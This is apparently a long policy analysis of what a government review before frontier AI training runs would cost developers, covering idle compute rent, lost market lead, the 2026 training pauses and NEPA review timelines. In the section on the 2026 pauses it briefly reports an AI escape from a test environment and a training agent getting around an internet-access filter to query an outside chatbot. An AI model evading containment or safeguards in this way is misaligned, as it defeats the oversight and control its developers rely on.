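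Even a hold this broad need not leave chips idle if enough customers are waiting to use them. In Dean and Larsen's example of a deliberate slowdown, the share of compute used for research that makes models more capable falls from 66% to 20%, and the share used to serve customers rises to 51%. The developer would give up much of that research but still earn revenue from its chips.

Safety research could use less of the idle compute. In the same authors' example of a company that isn't slowing down, research with little effect on capabilities uses 4% of compute, so it would have to grow several times over to fill a frontier cluster. Its value to the developer is also hard to price. Running tests that the developer would otherwise have run later saves compute later, which counts toward a. If the tests help persuade the reviewer to approve the run sooner, they reduce d.

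Finally, the developer could rent out the idle compute. SpaceX rented out capacity at Colossus II to Anthropic while training its Grok 5 model there, according to the prospectus passage that Willison quotes. But that deal was meant to last for years, and SpaceX charged a reduced fee in May and June while it brought the capacity online. A six-week rental might end before the tenant had everything running, and few tenants would pay full price for it.

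### What prevents a switch

Security measures can limit a cluster to one job. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. The restrictions are meant to make it harder for hackers to steal the models' weights, and letting in outside tenants would undermine that. The developer might still be able to use such a cluster itself. Anthropic plans to move more of its research into similar environments, which would leave more work for the protected chips during a wait. A reviewer that demands strict isolation should still expect less of the compute to be redeployed.

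The hardware can also make a training cluster less useful for other work. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, and engineers often have to adapt software before it runs well on a different kind of chip. A training cluster also has an expensive network so that all its chips can work on one model. Serving customers uses that network much less because a small group of chips can answer each request. A developer that switches the cluster to serving customers may therefore recover the rent of many small groups of chips, but not the extra it pays to have those groups connected.

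Leases may rule out subletting or require the supplier's consent. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute but also sell it to others, so they have little reason to let a tenant undercut their prices. A developer that can't sublet has to find enough work of its own to keep the compute busy, which is harder for a start-up with no product on sale than for Anthropic or OpenAI.

The last obstacle is timing. If a hold comes without notice, some of the compute sits idle while engineers find other jobs for the chips, move the data and test the software. A developer that expects approval any day will also want the cluster free when approval comes, so it will favour work it can drop at short notice. Experiments are suitable because engineers can save their progress and resume later, but promising the chips to a customer for the next three months is not.

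### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026. Although no government required them to, the episodes show what large developers do when they can't or won't start a run.

OpenAI's first pause followed the July escape from its test environment. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources toward safety. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) described a two-week halt to reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. By these accounts, OpenAI could keep serving customers with models it had already released. OpenAI did not say how many chips the pause freed, or how many of them went to safety work.

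The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause other training, evaluation and inference (running a finished model) with tool use for its most capable models. Coding agents depend on tools, so such a pause also limits the internal use that Emberson measured. The announcement did not cover less capable models, which could have used some of the chips. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, a condition that is hard to plan around. Of the 2026 pauses, this one most resembles an official hold imposed without notice and with no fixed end.

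Anthropic's delay was much easier to plan for. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposts a passage in which Amodei wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and the security of the weights. He said no incident had prompted the decision. According to WPXI, Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company had already told investors on 26 October that it was delaying a pretraining run by more than a month, so it had at least some days to find other work for the chips.

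Much of Anthropic's other work continued. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to the blog Tech Trenches. Mathur reports that it also moved dozens of technical employees to security and safety projects, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and is now moving more than 100 others. These moves probably gave the safety projects more use for compute, but they also left fewer people to run experiments that could have used the idle compute.

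Amodei gave dates and reasons for the delay but didn't say how the chips were being used during it. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and was moving on to post-training, as it would have done anyway. If so, the idle cost could be close to zero. Another commenter replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause, though that assumes someone at Anthropic would see the move to post-training as deceptive.

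Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date either. It still infers that something moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That is a reasonable inference about the date, but it doesn't show how much compute was waiting. SpaceXAI was due to deliver the last of its capacity in December, so an outsider can't tell whether all the hardware for the run was ready in November. The first-half accounts support only the $1.4 billion ceiling.

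After the August pause, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that pacing had to be predictable and verifiable rather than ad hoc. Dean and Larsen's proposal would supply some of the missing evidence. Developers would log the chip-hours used by each job, sort the jobs into categories and publish totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version wouldn't stop a company determined to cheat, but they think an auditor could keep the error to about 6% with extra measures. These records would let an outsider measure how much of a held cluster went to other work, although valuing that work would still take judgment.

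### Six weeks on the standard cluster

The table applies the idle cost formula to a 42-day wait, about the length of Anthropic's delay. It uses the H100's one-year contract rent from March, its more recent transaction price, and the November index price for the B300.

| Share of value recovered | H100, $5.6 million a day | H100, $6.6 million a day | B300, $17.3 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $237 million | $276 million | $725 million |
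| Half | $118 million | $138 million | $362 million |
| 90% | $24 million | $28 million | $72 million |

The share recovered matters much more than the choice between the two H100 prices. A developer with unmet customer demand, several weeks' notice and an unrestricted cluster might recover 90%, while one with an isolated cluster and nothing to sell might recover almost none. Half is a reasonable working guess for a large developer that doesn't know when approval will come, but no developer has published the data needed to check it.

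The share also depends on how long the wait lasts, because switching takes time. Suppose a developer needs seven days in total to move an H100 cluster to other work and back, and that work is worth 80% of the rent. In a 42-day wait, the developer loses seven full days and a fifth of the other 35, which equals 14 days' rent, or $92 million. In a 10-day wait, the loss is 7.6 days' rent, or $50 million. The longer wait lasts more than four times as long but costs less than twice as much.

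## What does a later model cost its developer?

Even if a developer finds good work for every chip during a wait, its new model arrives late. The profit it loses from this delay is the lateness cost, L(d). This cost has no market price, so an estimate has to start from how long a new model stays ahead of its rivals and how much the developer earns from that lead.

Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued in June 2026 that developers lose a lot when a release is delayed. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that frontier models cost an enormous amount to train and that developers recoup much of it in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and margins shrink, so every week of delay uses up part of that period. Ball has also announced, in the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that he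 is joining the company to build a policy team. OpenAI would gain from faster approvals, which is a good reason to check his argument but doesn't make it wrong.

Ball was writing about limits on releasing models, which apply after the developer has paid for training. A developer that has not started training can still limit its loss by cancelling the run and using the chips for something else. A 90-day run on the standard H100 cluster uses $594 million of compute, at $6.6 million a day. If the developer expected the model to bring in $1.5 billion, withdrawing on the first day would limit its loss to about $900 million, however long the review would have taken.

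Ball also complained that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve only the companies the government lets in. That objection doesn't apply to a review before training, which postpones sales but does not restrict who may buy the finished model.

### How long does a lead last?

Epoch AI's figures support Ball's claim that the window is short. The median lead is about seven weeks, after which customers can typically get a model at least as good from another developer. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, lag the frontier by about four months. By then, any company with enough chips can run a comparable model itself, and margins presumably fall further.

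If rivals will catch up on a fixed date regardless of the review, a 42-day wait shortens a 49-day lead by 86% and a 120-day lead by 35%.

If each day of lead is worth the same, both developers lose the same amount, 42 days' worth. But the developer with the shorter lead has only a week of it left in which to earn back the cost of training at the higher margin.

The value of a day's lead is the hardest number to find. Suppose leading adds profit equal to 10% of revenue. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so each day of delay would cost it $18.5 million, and 42 days $776 million. At 5% the 42-day loss would be $388 million, and at 20% about $1.6 billion. Even the $388 million loss is more than the idle cost of a 42-day wait on either standard cluster if the developer recovers half the compute's value. The 10% is only an assumption, and the later dollar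 estimates of L(d) rise and fall with it.

This calculation also assumes that a model earns as much in its first week as in its seventh. But business customers need time to test a new model and switch to it. If the extra profit grows steadily from zero until rivals catch up, a late release cuts off the most profitable days. The 42-day wait would then take 98% of the profit from a 49-day lead and 58% of the profit from a 120-day one. If customers rush to a new model and then lose interest, the loss is smaller than it would be with constant profit.

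A developer can still lose customers to a delay after its lead is gone, because it is selling an older model against newer ones and some customers will leave. Those who sign a year's contract elsewhere stay away long after the delay ends. If Anthropic lost 1% of its revenue for a year, at its third-quarter rate, its sales would fall by about $675 million.

A developer can also fall behind on overall benchmark scores and still keep the customers it cares most about. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, but did not lead on software engineering.

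Anthropic's third quarter suggests that falling behind for a while doesn't drive most customers away. Mowshowitz writes that the practical quality of the company's models fell behind its rivals' for a time, yet its revenue rose 45% from the previous quarter. He considers that slow by Anthropic's standards and mentions other possible causes for the slower growth, including concerns about data retention and a seasonal dip in use. These results suggest that the company lost some growth rather than most of its existing business, so a premium of 5% to 20% of revenue seems more reasonable than a much larger one.

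### What if every rival waits too?

If a review delays every frontier developer by the same 42 days, rivals also catch up 42 days later, so the developer keeps its whole lead and earns the same profit later. In the example, a seven-week lead is worth $905 million, and receiving that money 42 days late costs about $10 million at 10% annual interest. The developer also loses whatever customers would have paid to have a better model sooner, regardless of who was ahead.

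L(d) therefore depends mostly on how much longer one developer waits than its rivals, so variation in review length can hurt a developer. If reviews average 42 days but one company's takes 22 and its rival's takes 62, the rival loses 40 days, or 82% of a seven-week lead.

A report summarised by Fudan University concludes that a laboratory that stops alone falls behind technically and commercially, so it recommends a pause that leading laboratories in several countries begin together and can verify. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's S-1 to mean that the company is unwilling to pace development unless the rest of the industry does too.

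Anthropic delayed its pretraining by at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, said that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. If so, Anthropic may have fallen behind by less than six weeks.

An American law wouldn't delay developers abroad. A 42-day delay for every American developer would take 23% of a six-month lead over Chinese models or 12% of a 12-month lead, the two ends of Amodei's estimate. If the four-month lag of open models is a better guide to foreign competition, the delay would take 35% of the lead. Some American customers would be slow to switch to a Chinese supplier, so a developer might lose less money by falling behind a Chinese rival than by falling the same number of days behind a domestic one.

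When one company waits alone, rivals gain much of the $776 million it loses. Very little revenue changes hands if every company waits, but all users go without a better model for six weeks, so a legislator who counted only the developers' losses would miss most of the cost.

### The delayed releases of 2026

No developer has published what a delayed training run cost it. The closest comparisons are delayed or interrupted releases, and there were several in 2026.

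In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview. OpenAI could still sell to approved customers, so each day of the preview probably cost it less than a day of a complete hold would have. The difference would depend on how soon the government approved its largest customers.

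Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already on sale when the government's export controls took it off the market for about 18 days, or 37% of a seven-week lead. A suspension may cost more per day than a late release because customers have already built the model into their work and have to switch back. Anthropic's slower growth the next quarter can't be used to measure the suspension's cost, since the other factors Mowshowitz cites would also have slowed growth. The two cases also overlapped in June, so OpenAI and Anthropic may each have lost less to the other than if it alone had been restricted.

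Claude Mythos is the most informative case. Anthropic held it back from February to June, and Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. Four months is more than twice as long as a seven-week lead, so if Anthropic lost only part of its lead, Mythos must have been much further ahead than a typical model. Amodei has a reason to present the delay as a sacrifice, and he gave no dollar figure, but his statement is the closest a developer has come to estimating its own L(d).

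Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that Anthropic delayed the release of the first Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the new technology was. Anthropic still became one of the largest AI developers, though nobody can know how much more it would have earned by releasing Claude earlier.

Release delays are only a proxy for training delays. A company that holds back a finished model can usually keep using it for its own research, but one that is waiting to train has no new model to use. That company can spend the time improving its methods, though, whereas a finished model gains little from waiting.

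### Why the share price says little

On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45, according to WPXI. The rise is only weak evidence that investors thought the delay would be cheap, although the price might have fallen if they had expected it to be very expensive.

Anthropic had disclosed the delay in its prospectus on 26 October, before the shares went on sale, so the opening price on 19 November could already have reflected it. Amodei's essay also proposed a law that would slow Anthropic's rivals, which investors might have welcomed.

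Index funds were another reason to buy, because MSCI, whose stock indexes many funds copy, was adding Anthropic at the close that Monday. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the shares had risen about 11% on the Friday and were up more than 3% before trading opened on Monday. But joining an index doesn't always raise a share price. SpaceX shares fell almost 7% the day the company joined the Nasdaq 100, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

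Anthropic's share price was also swinging too widely for one day's movement to mean much. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) reports a low of $73.85 on 25 November and a close of $121.04 on 3 December, a rise of 64% in eight days. A loss of $776 million is less than 1% of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its share sale, and the whole company is worth far more than $81 billion. Even if every investor had accepted the $776 million estimate, its effect on the price would have been too small to see.

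### The gain from starting later

A run that starts later can use better methods, and sometimes better chips. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out how this limits the length of a sensible run. Suppose a developer has to finish by a deadline D and starts at time s. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate of g a year, the effective compute it can put into the model is proportional to:

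e^(g × s) × (D − s)

Waiting makes each day of training more productive but leaves fewer days before the deadline. The two effects balance when the run length, D − s, equals 1/g. A developer planning a longer run would get a better model by starting later, while one planning a shorter run should start at once.

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues estimated g at 0.28 for hardware and 0.54 for algorithms, which gives a longest sensible run of 1.2 years. Epoch AI has since raised its estimates. It now estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that computing power per dollar rises 35% a year. As continuous rates, these are 1.10 and 0.30, so the longest sensible run is 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months.

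A developer whose cluster is already idle gains less from waiting, because its chips don't improve. New chips may arrive during the wait, since total compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But the developer would have received its share of those chips anyway, and Epoch AI thinks engineers could connect them partway through a run. Waiting therefore gives the developer only better algorithms, so g is 1.10.

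Suppose the developer planned to train for T days and waits d days. With better algorithms, it can reach the same result in T × e^(−g × d) days, where d is converted to years in the exponent. After a 42-day wait, this is 88% of the original training time. The model is then late by:

d − T × (1 − e^(−g × d))

The table applies this to a 42-day wait and values each day of lateness at $18.5 million, as before.

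| Planned training time | Training time saved | Days late | Lateness cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 11 days | 31 days | $579 million |
| 180 days | 21 days | 21 days | $381 million |
| 270 days | 32 days | 10 days | $184 million |

The developer recovers about a quarter of the delay on a 90-day run and about three-quarters on a 270-day run. This recovery matters more as runs get longer, and Epoch AI estimates that frontier training times have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

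A shorter run also frees the cluster sooner. Saving 11 days on the H100 cluster is worth about $71 million, roughly half of the $138 million that idling costs when the developer recovers half the compute's value during the wait. The developer could instead train for the full 90 days and get a better model, with 13% more effective compute, but it can't get that full improvement and also finish early.

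These gains are uncertain, mainly because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Epoch AI's range is a factor of two to six a year, so a six-week hold would save between seven and 17 days on a 90-day run. Progress is also uneven, and a given six weeks may produce nothing useful. New methods need testing on small models before they are used in a large run, so if the hold stops those experiments too, much of the gain is lost.

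### When one late model delays the next

Developers use each new model to help build its successor, so a delay to one model can delay the next. If this effect were strong enough, a short review could set a company back by months.

According to Mowshowitz, the core business plan in Anthropic's S-1 is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company added in an amended filing that it may soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated AI-driven progress. But it had not found that any current model had crossed that threshold.

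Outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and spent August to October inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that METR called its evidence from staff very hard to interpret.

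Even if METR's central estimate is right, only part of a delay carries over to the next model. An 80% share of the speed-up means that AI made research about 1.8 times as fast over the year. If Anthropic introduced two major models in that time, each made research about a third faster. If a new model then arrives 42 days late, researchers keep working with the old one and do 42 days' worth of work instead of 56. Once they have the new model, they need about ten days to make up the difference.

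The next model is therefore about ten days late, the one after it about three, and the one after that less than a day. Together the later models lose about 14 days, which would add about $260 million to the lateness cost at $18.5 million a day. If each model makes research r times as fast, a share of 1 − 1/r of the delay carries over to the next one, or half at r = 2. The delays would compound strongly only if each model sped up research many times over.

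That could happen. Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by the company's own index, up from less than 1% in February. But METR found that most of the gain so far came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone, which suggests people still limit the pace.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) finds an even smaller effect. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, used a model of AI progress to estimate how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive if a developer delayed pretraining by six weeks but continued its other research. The median delay was two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. He favours a much longer slowdown, so he has some reason to regard six weeks as too little. His estimate concerns the date of a capability rather than a company's profits, but it is further evidence against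 strong compounding.

Repeated waits have a larger effect. Lifland also modelled Amodei's proposed speed limit, under which developers would wait before using each new model for research. A 14-day wait for each model throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and 3.5 to five months, respectively. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. A review of every frontier run would also cause repeated delays, but the developer could use each model for research as soon as it was finished.

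## How long do NEPA reviews take, and what would such a wait cost?

Most examples so far have used a wait of 42 days, the length of Anthropic's own delay, but a government review could take far longer. Environmental impact statements, the longest type of NEPA review, typically took more than three years in the 2010s, and those finished in 2024 typically took more than two.

### The record for impact statements

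The main record of how long NEPA reviews take is *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2018)* (2020), published by the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees NEPA. It covers 1,276 environmental impact statements (EISs). CEQ timed them from the notice of intent, in which an agency announces that it is starting an EIS, to the record of decision, in which it announces what it will do. The mean was 4.5 years and the median 3.5. A quarter of the EISs took less than 2.2 years, and a quarter took more than 6.0. Very long cases, including two that took 21 and 25 years, pull the mean well above the median.

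On average, agencies took two years and eight months to write a draft, another year and five months to answer comments and finish the statement, and five months to decide. The median review took 6.7 years at the Federal Highway Administration and 2.3 years at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may be the closest parallel to an AI regulator, since it is a specialist body handling a small number of technically difficult applications. It completed 40 statements in those nine years, with a median of 2.6 years.

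The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives a more recent median of 2.2 years, for final statements that agencies issued in 2024. The 2010–2018 median, measured the same way, was 3.2 years, so reviews became one year faster. The rest of the difference from the older figure of 4.5 years comes from how that figure was measured. It is a mean rather than a median, which adds one year, and it counts time up to the decision rather than the final statement, which adds another 0.3 years.

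An applicant can't start work until the decision is issued, so counting only to the final statement understates the wait. In CEQ's data, the median time between the final statement and the decision was 2.8 months, and the mean was 5.3 months. For 2021 to 2024, the median time from notice to decision was 2.5 years, and the mean was 3.8 years.

| Year of final statement | Median time from notice | Share finished within two years |
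|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.6 years | 24% |
| 2020 | 3.0 years | 30% |
| 2021 | 2.5 years | 39% |
| 2022 | 2.8 years | 41% |
| 2023 | 2.5 years | 33% |
| 2024 | 2.2 years | 41% |

CEQ reports that the median review time was 20% lower in 2024 than in 2010, which implies a 2010 median of about 2.75 years. Part of the improvement since 2019 therefore reversed an earlier slowdown.

According to the CEQ report, agencies finished 39% of all final statements from 2021 to 2024 within two years of the notice. Accounts of the report often quote this figure but disagree about what it means. (The share for 2021 alone is also 39%.) C3 News Magazine's *Permitting Speeds Up, but 61% of Reviews Are Still Late* treated the rest as overdue. But Congress didn't set a two-year limit until June 2023, and any review that took more than two years and ended by December 2024 must have begun by December 2022, before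 the limit existed.

### Assessments and exclusions

The Council on Environmental Quality estimates that impact statements make up only about 1% of NEPA reviews. Most of the others are categorical exclusions, in which an agency confirms that a project belongs to a type that normally has no significant effect. Zapatka and Landau (2026) write in *NEPA by the Numbers* that an exclusion takes days or weeks. They found that 91% of the approximately 32,000 energy-related reviews they examined were exclusions.

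Environmental assessments fall in between. Nobody has government-wide data on them, but the Department of Transportation's took 9.6 months on average. That average is probably too low because it covers only assessments that began and ended between 2021 and 2023, which leaves out any still unfinished at the end of 2023.

A frontier training run would probably need the AI equivalent of an impact statement, at least at first. An agency can exclude a type of project from detailed review only if it has a record showing that such projects are normally harmless, and no such record exists for runs at the limit of current capability. Zapatka and Landau found that larger solar projects were more likely to face the more demanding reviews, and an AI regulator would presumably concentrate on the largest runs too. After several years of uneventful reviews, the regulator might be able to exclude some of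 those runs.

### The 2023 deadlines

The Fiscal Responsibility Act, which took effect on 3 June 2023, added deadlines to NEPA. The agency in charge must finish an EIS within two years and an EA within one, counted from the earliest of three dates: when the agency decides that the law requires the document, when it tells the applicant that a right-of-way application is complete, and when it issues a notice of intent.

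An agency that can't meet the deadline may extend it after consulting the applicant, but only by as much time as it needs to finish. It doesn't need the applicant's consent. If the agency misses the deadline, the applicant can ask a court to set a new schedule. That schedule may run up to 90 days from the court's order, or longer if the agency needs more time to comply with other laws. The agency must also explain each missed deadline in an annual report to Congress.

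If an agency misses its deadline, the project still cannot begin, and the applicant's only remedy is a court order telling the agency to hurry. The deadline also covers only the environmental impact statement (EIS). CEQ's regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), which it has since withdrawn, ended the time limit when the final EIS came out and set no maximum time for the decision that follows.

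Suppose an agency misses its two-year deadline and the applicant gets a court order the next day, which is unrealistically fast. If the agency uses all 90 days and then takes the median 2.8 months to decide, the applicant will have waited about 905 days, or nearly two and a half years. If the agency had extended the deadline instead, the applicant would presumably have had to persuade the court that the extension was longer than necessary.

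### Did the deadlines make reviews faster?

The median review time fell by 1.4 years between 2019 and 2024, but 1.1 years of that drop had happened by 2021, before the deadlines existed.

The Biden administration claimed credit for the trend. The Council on Environmental Quality's *New Data Shows Biden-Harris Administration Improved Speed of Federal Permitting* (2025) put the reduction at eight months, or 23%, compared with the previous administration. That matches the fall in the median from 3.1 years in 2017–2020 to 2.4 in 2021–2024. But a typical statement issued in 2021 had begun in 2018 or 2019, so the previous administration did much of the work on it.

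The deadlines may have contributed to the drop in 2024, but the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) groups statements by the year they were finished, which would make new reviews look fast in any case. A review that began after the law took effect in June 2023 could appear in the 2024 figures only if it took less than 19 months, so the figures leave out slower reviews that began at the same time. CEQ acknowledges this problem and suggests survival analysis, which also accounts for reviews still under way. In January 2025, it wrote that it was too early to measure the deadlines' effect.

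Agencies could also meet a deadline by doing more of the work before the review period officially starts, because they control all three events that can start it. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) reported in 2020, three years before the deadlines, that some agencies published a notice only after they had gathered environmental data and consulted the main participants, and that some procedures required applicants to supply much of the information first. The deadlines give agencies a stronger reason to do this. Neither of CEQ's reports measures the time before the notice, so a shorter official review could mean a shorter wait or only a later starting date. An AI developer whose cluster was ready would lose the same rent whether the wait came before or after the official start.

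The Council on Environmental Quality (2025) collected agencies' first reports on missed deadlines and counted 153 late EAs and two late EISs between June 2023 and June 2025. Almost no two-year EIS deadline could have expired by then, so the low EIS count doesn't show that agencies were finishing on time. The EA count is hard to interpret without knowing how many were due, and agencies reported voluntarily. The Army Corps of Engineers, which issues permits for work in rivers and wetlands, accounted for 85 of the late EAs.

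Judging by the Council on Environmental Quality's list of individual cases, an agency can miss a NEPA deadline by months, or replace it with a later one, without much consequence. The Army Corps of Engineers extended the deadline for a Louisiana drainage project four months after it had passed. The review of a hydrogen project missed its deadline in November 2024, the applicant resubmitted the project the following April, and the Corps set a new deadline of April 2026. An assessment for a cyber force building at Fort Meade waited from January to May 2025 for a single signature.

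### What has changed since 2025

In 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed what agencies have to study in NEPA reviews. The case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, concerned a proposed railway in Utah and was the Court's first on the scope of these reviews in two decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*. Under CEQ's guidance on the ruling, quoted in the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*, an agency need not analyse the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, fall outside its authority or would have to be started by somebody else. Narrower studies should take less time, though nobody has yet measured how much less.

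CEQ also withdrew its government-wide regulations on 11 April 2025, after court decisions and an executive order. Agencies and courts had applied such regulations for nearly five decades (Congressional Research Service, 2025). President Carter had ordered them in 1977, partly to reduce paperwork (CEQ, Federal Register, 2026). CEQ made the withdrawal final in January 2026 because it had concluded that it lacks the power to bind other agencies, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

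Each agency now relies mainly on its own procedures. Another law firm, Van Ness Feldman, reports that public comment on draft documents has become largely discretionary. This could save considerable time, since agencies used to take an average of 17 months after the draft to answer comments and finish the statement. E&E News' *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency has proposed procedures that its administrator says would set "hard deadlines".

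Applicants can now pay for a faster review. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Section 112 of NEPA* explains that, under a July 2025 law, an EA is due 180 days after payment and an EIS one year after the notice of intent. The U.S. Code's *Project sponsor opt-in fees for environmental reviews* (2025) sets the fee at 125% of the review's expected cost. This would be cheap for an AI developer. If the agency expected a review to cost $20 million (an invented figure), the fee would be $25 million, less than four days' rent on the H100 cluster. The paid EA also has an advantage over the 2023 deadlines, because its clock starts when the applicant pays.

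The Interior Department went further in April 2025 with emergency procedures for certain energy and mineral projects, aiming to finish an EA in about 14 days and an EIS in about 28. An agency can evidently promise a review in weeks if it skips most of the usual steps, but that doesn't show whether such a review is still worth having.

President Trump signed the newest change, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, on 3 December 2026. The Senate had passed it by 62 votes to 33, according to CBS News' *Senate passes bipartisan permitting reform bill designed to boost energy projects*. Mint's *What’s in the Landmark Permitting Bill Heading to Trump’s Desk* reports that the act narrows the scope of NEPA reviews and requires agencies to finish full reviews within two years and smaller ones within one. Mint calls these deadlines tighter, but they are the same length as in 2023, so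 any tightening is presumably in the rules on extensions. The act also limits lawsuits.

Nobody can yet say how much time these changes have saved. The Council on Environmental Quality's *CEQ Publications and Reports* page lists no timelines report after January 2025, so the official timeline data predate the Supreme Court ruling, the withdrawal of the regulations and the introduction of paid review.

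### Time lost to lawsuits

An agency's approval doesn't always end the wait, because opponents can sue over the quality of the review. If a court issues an injunction, work stops. Even without one, an applicant or its lenders may hold off until they know the approval will stand.

Litigation can also delay an unfinished review. The Army Corps had almost finished an assessment connected with new traffic lanes on I-495 and I-270 when it paused its decision until a lawsuit ended. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) lists an expected finish of September 2025, eight months after the deadline. The time from notice to decision would include those eight months, but it excludes any delay from a lawsuit filed afterwards. CEQ's medians therefore understate the total wait for projects that end up in court.

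Until this December, opponents generally had six years to file a challenge under NEPA, or two years under the U.S. Code if the project was in a federal fast-track programme. Mint reports that the new permitting act cuts the period to 150 days and bars courts from issuing injunctions or cancelling permits. The act also prevents an administration from revoking permits that an earlier one granted, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. These provisions should make an approval much safer to act on, which is why energy developers wanted them and many environmental groups did not.

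Applicants who pay for a faster review can still be sued. An earlier version of the 2025 law would have exempted those reviews from court challenges, but according to the law firm Allen Matkins, Congress dropped the exemption after the Senate parliamentarian ruled that it didn't qualify for a budget bill.

The same choices would have larger effects on a training run. A 90-day run that started on the day of approval would finish 60 days before a 150-day filing period ended. If courts had no power to stop the run, an opponent could win the case after the model had already been trained. If they could stop it, a 60-day injunction at the start would idle an H100 cluster worth $6.6 million a day, at a cost of $395 million. A developer that waited out the filing period before starting would lose $986 million, even if nobody sued.

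### What these waits would cost

The table shows what each wait would cost in rent if the whole cluster stood idle and the rent never changed. It covers the standard cluster of 100,000 H100s, both at March's contract rent of $5.6 million a day and at the more recent transaction price of $6.6 million a day, and a cluster of 100,000 B300s at $17.3 million a day. These figures don't include the lateness cost.

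| Wait | Comparable review or delay | H100, March rent | H100, later rent | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Interior's target for an emergency EA | $79 million | $92 million | $242 million |
| 42 days | Anthropic's own delay | $237 million | $276 million | $725 million |
| 90 days | Usual maximum under a court order after a missed deadline | $508 million | $592 million | $1.6 billion |
| 180 days | Paid EA | $1.0 billion | $1.2 billion | $3.1 billion |
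| One year | EA deadline, or paid EIS | $2.1 billion | $2.4 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Two years | EIS deadline | $4.1 billion | $4.8 billion | $12.6 billion |
| 2.2 years | Median EIS in 2024, up to the final statement | $4.5 billion | $5.3 billion | $13.9 billion |

At March's rent, leaving the H100 cluster idle for two years would cost about as much as the $4 billion spent to buy and install it. At the later rent, the loss would reach $4 billion after 20 months. This loss shouldn't be added to the purchase price, which is a sunk cost.

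A constant rent is a strong assumption over two years. If rents fell by a fifth each year, as they did between 2023 and 2025, the two-year cost at the later H100 rent would be about $3.9 billion instead of $4.8 billion. If the shortage got worse, the cost would be higher. The estimates for waits of a few weeks are much more reliable.

No developer would leave a cluster idle for two years and pay the costs in the bottom rows of the table. Costs that high are a reason to do something else, such as switching the chips to other work. If switching took seven days and the other work was worth 80% of the rent, as in the earlier example, a two-year wait would cost about $1.0 billion, roughly a fifth of the cost of standing idle. The developer could probably do better than that, because it could sign long contracts with customers or tenants for a wait of that length.

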